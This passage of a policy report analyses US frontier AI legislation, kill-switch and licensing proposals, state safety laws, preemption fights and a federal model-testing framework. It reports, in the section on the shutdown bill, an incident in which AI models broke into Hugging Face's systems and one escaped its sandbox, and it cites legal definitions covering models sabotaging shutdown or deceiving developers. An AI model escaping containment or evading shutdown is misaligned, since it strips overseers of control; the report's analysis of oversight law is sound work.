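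None of the three House texts would create a licence for models. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 comes closer. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains that developers above a compute threshold would have to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before release. However, the bill only requires developers to take part in the tests and doesn't set a standard that models must meet, which a true licensing law would need.

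The Senate draft's two powers also differ in legal strength. Commerce would take a legal risk by building a licensing system on the duty of care alone, because a judge might apply the major questions doctrine and find the general language about reasonable steps too vague to authorize it. The power to block a release needs its own clause stating when Commerce can use it. The negotiators appear to have disagreed about this part of the bill. Newsquawk, citing Punchbowl, wrote that Anthropic had objected to giving Commerce an ongoing power to issue injunctions.

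The talks had stalled by 29 September, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026). Cruz said that any committee vote would have to wait for the session between the November election and the new Congress. Senator Bernie Sanders has since called for a pause in advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. But in Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (December 2026), lawmakers were already discussing what the next Congress would do. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

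### The incident behind the shutdown bill

A few days before Lieu and Moran introduced their bill, OpenAI disclosed that, during testing, two of its most advanced models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform. One of them, an unreleased version of GPT-5.6, escaped from its sandbox, an isolated testing environment, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports that lawmakers cited the break-in as support for mandatory shutdown controls.

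The incident helps explain the attention the bill received but probably not its wording, since the copy on Lieu's website is date-stamped 13 July, ten days before he introduced it. The bill defines a covered incident as one of several events that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", such as a model sabotaging a shutdown instruction or pursuing a goal its developer did not intend.

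OpenAI could therefore have argued that the AI Kill Switch Act did not apply to the Hugging Face incident because the models were being tested. The government would answer that the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and that the environment was no longer controlled once a model had left it. That is probably the better reading, but the bill does not define "other structured testing". Adding a sentence to the bill that covers any effect on a computer system whose owner had not agreed to the test could settle the matter.

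The FRONTIER Act has no such exception, and it expressly covers development and internal use. But its emergency power applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. If Sam McCandlish of Anthropic is right that a threshold at that level did not cover the Hugging Face incident, the government could not have used that power there either.

### Rulemaking and release dates

Even a well-drafted law usually needs agency rules before it has much effect. The agency may need months of research to write a proposal, and the public commonly has 60 days to comment on it. A major rule normally takes effect at least 60 days after the agency publishes the final version, and opponents can sue as soon as the rule is final. The table compares how long some of these steps have taken with the time between frontier model releases.

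| Process | Time taken |
|---|---|
| 16 federal rules that the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, studied in 2009 | About four years on average; the slowest took nearly 14 |
| A Commerce rule making cloud companies verify foreign customers | Three years from the president's order (January 2021) to a proposed rule (January 2024) |
| Anthropic's San Francisco case | 171 days from complaint to judgment (March to August 2026), before any appeal |
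| OpenAI's GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 | Four months (August to December 2025) |
| Anthropic's Mythos to Mythos 5 | About two months (April to June 2026) |

A company that releases a model every four months would release 12 during an average four-year rulemaking. Some would be minor updates, so the number overstates how much the technology would change. A rule that lists the tests a model must pass could still be out of date before it took effect, but a rule that makes developers publish a safety plan can stay the same through many releases.

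Statutory deadlines speed up rulemaking less than their wording suggests. The FRONTIER Act gives the under secretary 180 days to issue three sets of rules. In the cloud case, the president also set a 180-day limit, and Commerce took six times that long to publish a proposed rule. The AI Kill Switch Act allows only 90 days, so a 60-day comment period would leave a month to write the proposal and to read and answer the comments.

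Legislation also tends to come late. Mark and Scher point out that Congress created the Federal Aviation Administration after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. They doubt that lawmakers could safely wait for an equivalent AI disaster.

### Interim rules and adjustable thresholds

Congress can let an agency put a rule into force before taking public comments. Agencies may already do this when they have "good cause", but judges interpret that exception narrowly, so an explicit instruction in the statute is safer. In October 2006 Congress told the Department of Homeland Security to issue interim rules on security at chemical plants within six months, and the department published them the following April. The programme ran for 16 years on temporary authority, until Congress let it lapse in July 2023.

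The FRONTIER Act contains no such instruction. It requires the ordinary procedure for every rule, so the under secretary could bypass that procedure only through the good-cause exception. But the Act's emergency power does not depend on any rules, so the secretary could use it on the day the bill became law.

Thresholds are easier to keep current if an agency can change them without a new law. The FRONTIER Act lets the under secretary raise its compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them, so the under secretary could not extend the law to smaller training runs if better algorithms made them dangerous. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, so the secretary could not have stopped them with an emergency order, and the under secretary could not have lowered the threshold to include them.

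The AI Kill Switch Act is more flexible. Every year, Homeland Security would have to revisit the definitions of the companies and technology the law covers, and could broaden or narrow them. The bill lists factors for the department to consider, including the cost to small businesses and the models' capabilities, which should help defend it against a claim that Congress had delegated too much authority. But this flexibility also means that a company cannot know two years ahead whether the law will cover it.

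### Emergency orders that expire

A time limit on an emergency order makes officials look at the evidence again. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, an order would last until the department withdrew it or a court set it aside. The FRONTIER Act has two stages, which would work as follows if the secretary used all the time available.

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The secretary serves a provisional order after a preliminary finding, and the company must comply |
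| 10 | Last day for the company to ask for a hearing |
| 40 | The secretary must decide the outcome of a hearing requested on day 10 |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless a final order, with a full written finding, has replaced it |
| 135 | The final order lapses unless the secretary makes a new finding |

The secretary must normally give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem before issuing a provisional order, but can skip both if the danger is too urgent to wait. At the hearing, the secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order and must hand over the information behind it.

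The bill's main weakness is that no court can review a provisional order, which can last 45 days, until the secretary has issued a final one. If a provisional order lapses, or the secretary withdraws it after five weeks, the company may never get a ruling on whether it was lawful. The June order would have started and ended in that time. The secretary could not repeat the order on the same facts, but a second one based on "materially different" facts would start another 45 days.

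The exception for constitutional claims covers only claims that the emergency section, or the secretary's structure or authority under the Act, is unconstitutional. It might not apply to a company that thought the secretary was punishing it for criticism, because the company would be challenging one particular order. Judges are reluctant to read a statute as barring constitutional claims, so the company might still get a hearing, but it would spend the first weeks arguing about whether the court could hear its case.

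Aviation law has a better procedure. When the Federal Aviation Administration grounds an operator with immediate effect, the operator has 48 hours to ask the National Transportation Safety Board to review whether there is a real emergency, and the board must answer within five days. The AI Kill Switch Act sets the same two time limits, but the company's petition goes back to the department that issued the order, and counts as refused if the department doesn't answer. Sending the petition to a separate body would add little delay. In the FRONTIER Act, Congress could let a judge decide within five days whether the secretary had any evidence of an emergency, and leave the full case for later.

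The two bills also differ on court review. The FRONTIER Act sends challenges to the district court in Washington, which must set a schedule within ten days and may overturn a final order only on the usual grounds, such as arbitrariness. The AI Kill Switch Act sends them straight to the D.C. Circuit. This removes one stage of litigation, but the bill sets no deadline for a ruling and does not require the department to give the company written reasons. Appeals judges do not normally hear witnesses, so they would need a good written record.

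### Steps short of a shutdown

A power to shut down a model completely may be too drastic to use. If hospitals and banks depend on the model, officials may hesitate to stop it even when they are worried, and the company will argue in court that the order does more damage than the model. Both bills therefore include lesser measures.

The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to suspend particular users and shut a model down altogether. Homeland Security would also consider requiring them to be able to slow a model down, turn off a single capability, or move customers to an earlier version. The FRONTIER Act lets the secretary limit a restriction to certain people or uses, or to the time a specified safeguard is missing. If one jailbreak had made Fable a risk, an order could have suspended its coding functions until Anthropic had trained the new classifier.

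To prevent evasion, the FRONTIER Act would also extend an order against a model to fine-tuned versions of it and, unless the order provides otherwise, to any later model trained in substantial part on its outputs. This would stop a company from renaming a model and releasing it again. The order would also bind outsiders who knew of it and worked with the developer to get around it, but not someone unconnected to the developer who had downloaded the weights months earlier.

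### Whether licensing protects large companies

Large companies can spread the cost of lawyers and auditors over far more revenue than start-ups can, and a regulator that talks mostly to large companies may come to share their view of what is safe. The Washington Examiner quotes critics who called the June draft "a giveaway to the AI industry and a handful of trillion-dollar companies". They objected mainly to its limits on state laws, but opponents of licensing make the same charge against it.

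Between 1950 and 1974 the U.S. Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided which airlines could operate, received 79 applications to start scheduled domestic services and granted none. The board had to decide whether the public needed another airline, and existing airlines could argue that it did not. Safety regulators at the Federal Aviation Administration do not have to decide this. An AI law could likewise forbid the agency that approves models to consider whether the market needs another developer.

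The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act answer this charge by pointing to its tiered requirements. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Representative Scott Franklin says the act concentrates on "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models". Any developer above the compute threshold must publish reports on its models and report serious incidents. A yearly audit applies only to those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. Continuous checks by a licensed auditor start at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. A start-up that spent $300 million a year on AI would be exempt from even the yearly audit, because its three-year total would be $900 million.

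These tiers address the cost of compliance better than they address large companies' influence over the rules. The safety plans must draw on "widely-accepted" industry practices, which today's largest companies mostly wrote. The test for acceptable risk may also favour established products. A model with 500 million users has larger expected benefits than a new rival, so an auditor could accept more risk from it. Congress could avoid this by having auditors compare each model with the safest practical way of offering the same service.

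### Whether officials would abuse the power

Opponents of a shutdown power also fear that a president would use it against companies that criticise him or refuse to build what he wants. The supply-chain designation gives this fear a basis. Under the FRONTIER Act, the decision belongs to the Secretary of Commerce, whom the president can dismiss. The secretary must consult the Under Secretary for AI Security but does not need her agreement. A technical assessment is required only for a full finding, and only if the secretary has already published assessment methods, so a secretary can avoid the assessment by never publishing them.

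Supporters can reply that officials already pressure AI companies without such a law. The June export letter gave no details of the danger, had no expiry date, and was something Congress had exempted from most judicial review. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary would have to state the basis for an order and the conditions for lifting it, and send Congress a copy within three days. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

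That last clause is valuable, but officials could get around it by giving a different reason. For example, a letter about the risk that a model would reach Chinese military intelligence might fall outside it. The clause also wouldn't cover orders against models below the compute threshold. Drafters could close part of the gap by covering every order that takes a model of any size away from the general public on safety or security grounds.

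Congress might instead give the decision to a bipartisan independent commission. But since 2020 the Supreme Court has narrowed Congress's power to protect such officials from dismissal, so the commission might be less independent than its sponsors hoped. Requiring a judge's approval would be more reliable. The secretary could stop a model at once but would have to persuade a judge within, say, seven days to keep the order in force. A secretary with a test result showing a real emergency should be able to do that, while one whose only evidence was a hostile interview would probably not try.

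## State laws and federal attempts to override them

While those bills waited in Congress, California enacted its own frontier AI law, followed by New York and Illinois. All three laws require developers to disclose how they manage risk and to report serious incidents, but none lets an official block a model's release.

### What the three laws require

The laws share a core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). They cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and most of the duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish and follow a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. They must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and regularly send the state a confidential summary of the risks from models they use internally.

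| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | December 2025; amended 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Registration from 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the attorney general |
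| Registration | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Who sues | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require a report to a suitable authority within 24 hours.

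The duty of developers to follow their own frameworks is the strongest part of the template. If a developer promises to hold back any model that fails a certain test and then releases one that failed, the attorney general can sue. But SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) also lets a developer withdraw such a promise by changing its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

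The definition of a reportable incident is narrow. Theft of model weights or loss of control counts only if someone is killed or injured. Other harm counts only if it is catastrophic, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk. OpenAI would probably have had to report its models' break-in at Hugging Face only if it fell into this last category.

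Illinois added an audit requirement. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and that the developer may not tie the auditor's pay to the result. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act, not whether the model is safe, so a developer could pass by carefully following a weak framework.

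Of the state laws, New York's looks most like licensing. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the amended RAISE Act, bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. But the statement mainly lists names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the Act does not let the office reject one because a model is dangerous. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1 per cent of the annual revenue of the smallest company covered.

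### Whether legal risk explains the lack of an approval rule

States license doctors, insurers and casinos under their general power to protect the public, and no federal statute stops them from licensing AI models. They would face the same free-speech objections as Congress, since the First Amendment binds states too. A state approval rule would carry a real legal risk, but the history of state AI laws suggests that this risk was not the main reason they left out such a rule.

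California's legislature passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required them to be able to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it judged models by their size and cost instead of how people used them. He did not argue that the state lacked the power to enact it. A California Legislature analysis of SB 53, the successor bill, lists how lawmakers then softened it. For example, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, though the Constitution did not require this.

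New York similarly amended the bill its legislature passed in June 2025, removing a prohibition on releases that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul objected to broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Her objection is partly legal, because courts can strike down vague laws, but drafters could have answered it by defining the risk more precisely.

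Disclosure requirements also carry legal risk. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. A developer could argue that an assessment of catastrophic risk is likewise an opinion the state has forced it to publish. California could reply that SB 53 requires disclosure about the safety of a company's own product and lets the company choose its methods.

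### How a state law can fall

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, valid federal law overrides state law. Congress can expressly override state law, as it did in the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which forbids states from regulating airlines' "rates, routes, or services".

Federal law can also displace a state law without mentioning it, if a company cannot obey both or if the state law obstructs what Congress or an agency set out to do. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver sued Honda under local law because her car had no airbag. She lost because federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several kinds of restraint. A federal rule that deliberately let AI developers choose their own safety tests might similarly displace a state law requiring a particular test. The voluntary testing under Executive Order 14409 does not amount to such a rule.

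Courts can strike down a state law even if Congress has passed no law on the subject. They read Congress's power over interstate commerce as an implied limit on the states, known as the **dormant Commerce Clause**. A state may not favour its own businesses over those of other states. Even a law that treats both alike can be struck down if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits.

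*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) is the leading recent case. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in pens too small to turn around in. The state consumes about 13 per cent of the country's pork but raises hardly any pigs, so nearly all the cost of the ban fell on farmers elsewhere. The Supreme Court rejected the producers' argument that a state law is almost always invalid if its practical effect is to control business in other states. It dismissed their case by five votes to four.

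The ruling considerably strengthens the legal defence of the frontier AI laws, because they apply equally to companies from every state and a developer can publish one framework for the whole country. Even a rule requiring state approval of models would have a reasonable defence. If New York refused to approve a model, the developer could block users there and sell it in every other state, much as a farmer can sell pork outside California.

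But the justices disagreed about burdens. The four dissenters would have let the producers try to prove that their burden was too heavy, and two justices in the majority ruled against the producers only because they had not alleged a substantial enough burden. Six of the nine would therefore have considered a stronger claim. A developer might have such a claim if one state's refusal to allow a model stopped it nationwide in practice, for instance because large customers with offices in New York would not buy a product they could not use there. An essay on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog argues that *Ross* does not permit many of the AI bills now before state legislatures, because states are supposed to be equals and none should impose its preferences on people who cannot vote there. This argument is stronger against a state ban on training methods used elsewhere than against a duty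 to report an incident.

### The executive order of December 2025

President Trump's order of 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, tried to roll back state laws without waiting for Congress. The order could not cancel any of them itself, because the Supremacy Clause gives priority to the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties, not to presidential orders. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a memorandum from President George W. Bush could not make Texas courts follow a ruling of the International Court of Justice, because neither a statute nor a treaty gave him that power.

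The order instead told federal agencies to put pressure on the states in several ways, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes.

| Instruction | Main legal difficulty |
|---|---|
| The Justice Department sets up a task force to sue states over AI laws | It still needs a constitutional or statutory ground for each case |
| The Commerce Department lists "onerous" state laws within 90 days | A listing has no effect on the law's validity |
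| Commerce withholds some broadband grants from the listed states | Congress did not attach a condition about AI laws to the grants |
| The Federal Communications Commission considers a disclosure standard that overrides state laws | Its power to preempt concerns telecommunications services |
| The Federal Trade Commission explains how its ban on deceptive practices applies to AI models | A policy statement does not bind courts |

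The threat to grants may matter most to a state governor, but it is legally doubtful. The Supreme Court lets Congress attach conditions to federal money that relate to the programme's purpose and are not coercive. In 1987 it let Congress withhold 5 per cent of highway funds from states with a drinking age below 21. In 2012 it rejected a threat to all of a state's Medicaid funding, which it called a "gun to the head". Congress had written the conditions in both cases. When the first Trump administration added its own conditions to policing grants for "sanctuary cities", federal appeals courts disagreed about whether it had the authority to do so.

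### The Justice Department in court

The order singled out only one state law, Colorado's, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The law required companies to take reasonable care that AI systems used in decisions such as hiring and lending did not discriminate. On 9 April 2026, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged the law in court on grounds that included free speech and interstate commerce.

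The federal government joined the case on 24 April. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* describes this as apparently the government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order. The government argued that Colorado had violated the Equal Protection Clause by making companies prevent unintentional disparities between groups while exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity (Justice Department, 2026). This argument did not depend on the order or on interstate commerce. It also had a procedural advantage, because the Civil Rights Act of 1964 gives the government a right to join equal protection cases that the attorney general certifies as important.

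Three days later, with both sides' agreement, a magistrate judge barred Colorado from enforcing the law against alleged violations until two weeks after a ruling on xAI's planned request for an injunction. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* shows no such ruling by mid-November. Colorado has meanwhile repealed the law. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported that a federal proposal in July still named it.

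xAI did worse in Minnesota, which banned AI tools that make realistic nude images of people from ordinary photographs, with a penalty of $500,000 per violation. The Justice Department backed xAI there too, according to Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*. On 4 September a federal judge refused a preliminary injunction, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the law before suing. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* notes that the judge did not discuss whether the law was constitutional. xAI has appealed.

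Neither case has produced a ruling on how far states may regulate AI, and neither concerns a frontier safety law. The equal protection argument would not help against SB 53, which does not mention race or sex. A challenge to SB 53 would more likely rely on the First Amendment, an argument the December order suggests by criticising laws that it says unconstitutionally compel companies to disclose information. The Minnesota ruling is a warning to developers that object to New York's law, because they have known its final text since March and a judge may ask why they waited to challenge it.

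### Preemption clauses in Congress

Congress can override state AI laws, which the president cannot, but it has struggled to agree on how to do so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The House version of the ban would have lasted ten years. The Institute for Law & AI calls the proposal unprecedented because it would have displaced an extremely broad category of state law and "replaced it with nothing".

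Such a ban also raises a constitutional question, because Congress cannot give orders to state legislatures. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court applied this rule to strike down a federal law that barred states from legalising sports betting. Congress may displace state law only by regulating private parties, which includes giving them a right to be free of state rules. A drafter can avoid most of the problem by setting federal duties for developers and stating that states may not add to them.

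The Great American AI Act draft of June 2026 would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on their use or deployment. According to an explanatory document from Representative Trahan's office, described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", with state attorneys general enforcing the federal standards. The draft itself did not distinguish federalizing these laws from preempting them.

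That could have led to a lawsuit. SB 53 requires a transparency report when a developer *deploys* a model, so California could have argued that this duty survived. A judge would give more weight to the words of the statute than to a document from one sponsor's office. Exceptions for "generally applicable" laws are similarly open to dispute. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* finds very little agreement among experts on what the phrase means in this context.

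The Senate negotiators' draft would also override state AI laws, according to Stan. Other designs would let states set stricter rules than Congress does. The table shows how four kinds of clause would affect Illinois's yearly audit.

| Kind of clause | Example | What would happen to the Illinois audit |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on state regulation | The House proposal of 2025 | The state could not enforce it, and no federal audit would replace it |
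| Federal standard that replaces state rules | Great American AI Act draft | Federal audits every six months would replace it |
| Federal minimum (a "floor") | Federal health privacy rules, which leave stricter state laws in place | It would stay, on top of any federal duties |
| Waiver | The Clean Air Act, under which California can apply to set stricter car standards | It would stay if a federal agency agreed |

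Hung (2026) favours a mixture of the last two, with federal baselines, waivers and rules that federal and state officials write jointly. A waiver gives a state less security than a floor, because a hostile administration can refuse to grant one.

Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, objected that the June draft turned the existing floor of state law into a federal ceiling. But the draft was stricter on audits and fines than any of the three state laws. States would still have lost the chance to respond to a new danger before Congress did.

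### One national rule or several

Supporters of a single federal rule argue that a model is a national product. The Center for Data Innovation's *Why Objections to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws Are Wrong* (2025) compares it to a bicycle, saying that states can make cyclists wear helmets but do not regulate bicycle design. The think tank adds that Congress, unlike the states, has to weigh national security and competition with China. *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”* warned lawmakers of a costly patchwork of laws, with more than 1,000 AI bills pending across the country.

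The patchwork argument is weaker for frontier safety than for AI in general. Most state AI bills concern other matters, and the three frontier laws, in California, New York and Illinois, have nearly identical definitions. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours meets the deadline in all three states. Latham & Watkins expects companies that already comply in California and New York to need only modest adjustments for Illinois before 2028. The states have also prepared for a federal standard. California can accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reports in place of its own, and its SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. The state laws could still diverge, since New York's new office can write further reporting rules.

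The national security argument is harder to answer. A state attorney general has no access to classified intelligence about what a model could do for a foreign military, and no state can negotiate with China. These are good reasons to leave decisions about blocking a model to the federal government, but they do not justify letting a company keep its safety tests secret until Congress acts.

Supporters of state action mostly cite that delay. When he signed the Illinois law, Governor JB Pritzker said that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had been "unwilling", the Daily Herald reported. Weinberg argues in *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug* that several legislatures working at once will try ideas that a single regulator would miss. The audit requirement supports his point, since Illinois adopted it after California and New York had passed laws without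 one, and the June draft in Congress also included a version. Weinberg wants a federal floor for the risks that Congress is best placed to handle, including threats to human survival, with states free to go further.

State laws give developers a reason to accept a federal law, but that bargaining power is lost once Congress preempts them. If Congress overrides the states in exchange for duties that depend on years of agency rulemaking, developers could spend those years under neither set of rules. Drafters can prevent this by keeping each state duty in force until the federal duty that replaces it takes effect. For now, timing favors the states, because New York's law and the first part of Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027, two days before the current Congress ends.

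## Whether agencies have the staff, skill and procedure to do the work

From January, New York's new AI office will need staff who can spot what is missing from a developer's incident report. Governments often assign such tasks without checking that anyone can do them. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 45 federal requirements on AI, which found public evidence that agencies had carried out a given requirement in fewer than 40 per cent of cases. Agencies may have met some of the others without publishing anything.

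An agency's capacity is easiest to judge against a particular job. To test a model, for example, an agency needs a clear mandate, the right to see the model and staff who can run the tests, and it may have some of these without the others. Executive Order 14409 is a useful case because it gave several agencies a difficult technical job and 60 days to prepare for it.

### What Executive Order 14409 asks of agencies

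President Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It divides the main work among the Treasury Department; the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's signals intelligence agency; and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks.

These agencies had to set up a classified process for testing how well a model can attack computer systems. The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", after consulting CISA and White House officials. The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is building is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", and help choose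 those partners. The public may wait longer, because the partners receive the model early.

The Commerce Department has only a consultative role, through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models. Treasury also leads a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for software flaws and the release of patches.

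Section 3(c) of the order says that nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This limit applies only to section 3, and another clause preserves agencies' powers under other laws, such as export control. A further clause prevents anyone from enforcing the order in court, so a developer that felt forced to wait for approval could not sue the government for breaking section 3(c).

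The table compares the order, and what journalists have learned about the framework, with what a reviewing body needs.

| Need | What the order and framework provide |
|---|---|
| Mandate | The NSA decides which models are covered, but the order names nobody to decide what follows from a bad result |
| Staff | A wider hiring route for cybersecurity specialists, but no new posts for testing models |
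| Technical skill | Considerable at the NSA for cyberattacks; the order requires no tests for biological weapons or loss of control |
| Access to models | Up to 30 days, if the developer agrees |
| Secure facilities | High-security storage and detailed logs of who uses a model |
| Budget | Existing funds only |
| Independence | The lead tester belongs to the Pentagon, which also buys AI models |
| Procedure for disagreement | None in the order |

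The NSA is a sensible choice for the tests themselves. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argues that testers can measure danger most objectively in cybersecurity, because a model either exploits a real vulnerability or fails to. It is much harder to agree on whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon.

The NSA's independence is more doubtful. Its director answers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department was in litigation with Anthropic in two courts when the order gave the agency this job. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to do the work instead. OpenAI also proposes strengthening CAISI and making it the government's main evaluator, according to the Institute for Security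 and Technology. A civilian body would still need the NSA's help with classified tests, but a different official could decide what to do about the results.

### A framework that few people have read

The White House said on 3 August that it had completed the framework on time. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the White House would not say what the framework contained or when companies would start using it. The order classifies the tests and the threshold but not the framework. An official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

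Companies reviewed the document at a White House meeting the next day. They could not scan or photograph it, so participants have had to rely largely on memory, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August gives the fullest account of the contents. The framework excludes open models and covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. During the review, the developer would limit its own employees' access to the model. Various officials would take part in the review instead of a single office, and they encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release.

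A developer that knew the test questions could train its model to fail them, and the questions might reveal how the NSA breaks into networks. These are good reasons to keep the tests secret, but they don't apply to an address for submissions, a timetable or a rule on who settles disputes. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests keeping the benchmarks classified but publishing a rough screen, based on computing power or capability, so that developers can tell whether to expect a review.

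Secrecy also makes the scheme harder to run. Semafor reports industry concern that companies that were not briefed may not volunteer because they know too little about the scheme. A new official or a company's new lawyer cannot look up what the two sides agreed if only a few people have the text. In September, one source summarised the definition of a covered model to Axios as "you know what I mean", and sources said that companies still did not know how to engage the government or who would review their models.

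The non-profit Protect Democracy sued on 1 September to obtain the Trump administration's AI testing framework, the names of participating companies and the framework's legal basis, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The two sides reached an agreement that month, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration then declined to produce key documents.

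The public may also be losing access to CAISI's test results. In its *CAISI Letter* (2026), sent on 26 June, the Office of Senator Budd asked the White House about reports that officials had told the centre to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. Outside researchers need to see some of the results to check or improve a government's tests.

### Whether the review is a licence in practice

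The Center for American Progress calls the scheme a licensing system that is voluntary only in name. It argues that more than one step created this system, but that the June export order against Anthropic's models implicitly threatened every other developer. It presents the staged release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 as an early result.

OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone on 26 June. At the government's request, it gave the model only to a small group of partners and told officials who they were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company was working with the government to release the model generally as fast as it could. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

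For those 12 days, OpenAI faced much of the burden of a licence without the usual protections. A licensing system normally has a duty to apply, an official who can refuse, a penalty for going ahead anyway, and a decision that the applicant can challenge. OpenAI had no legal duty to apply, but officials in effect refused an immediate public launch and later permitted one. The request carried no stated penalty, though OpenAI's lawyers would have known that Commerce had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models two weeks earlier. There was no formal decision for OpenAI to challenge.

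The episode is weaker evidence about the framework, which officials did not finish until August. OpenAI may also have had its own reasons to be cautious with a model that was good at hacking. Nobody outside the government and the companies knows whether later releases followed the same pattern. But the critics include people who usually disagree with the Center for American Progress about regulation. On the day OpenAI limited GPT-5.6, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the order as an involuntary preapproval system, and Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute used similar words in August.

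The administration defends a voluntary scheme by arguing that heavy regulation would slow American companies while they compete with China. The order says that the government will work "collaboratively" with industry and will not stifle innovation. The draft that Trump withdrew over this concern had allowed 90 days for the review. Officials could also start a voluntary scheme without waiting for Congress, and they can change the tests as models improve without the years that a federal rule usually takes. Engineers may speak more freely to a partner than to an inspector who can fine their employer.

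Just Security objects that a voluntary scheme cannot bind unwilling developers, although binding them is the main purpose of a safety rule. The scheme also depends on the companies that cooperate today continuing to do so. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes Joseph Hoefer as saying the scheme "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese open models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen.

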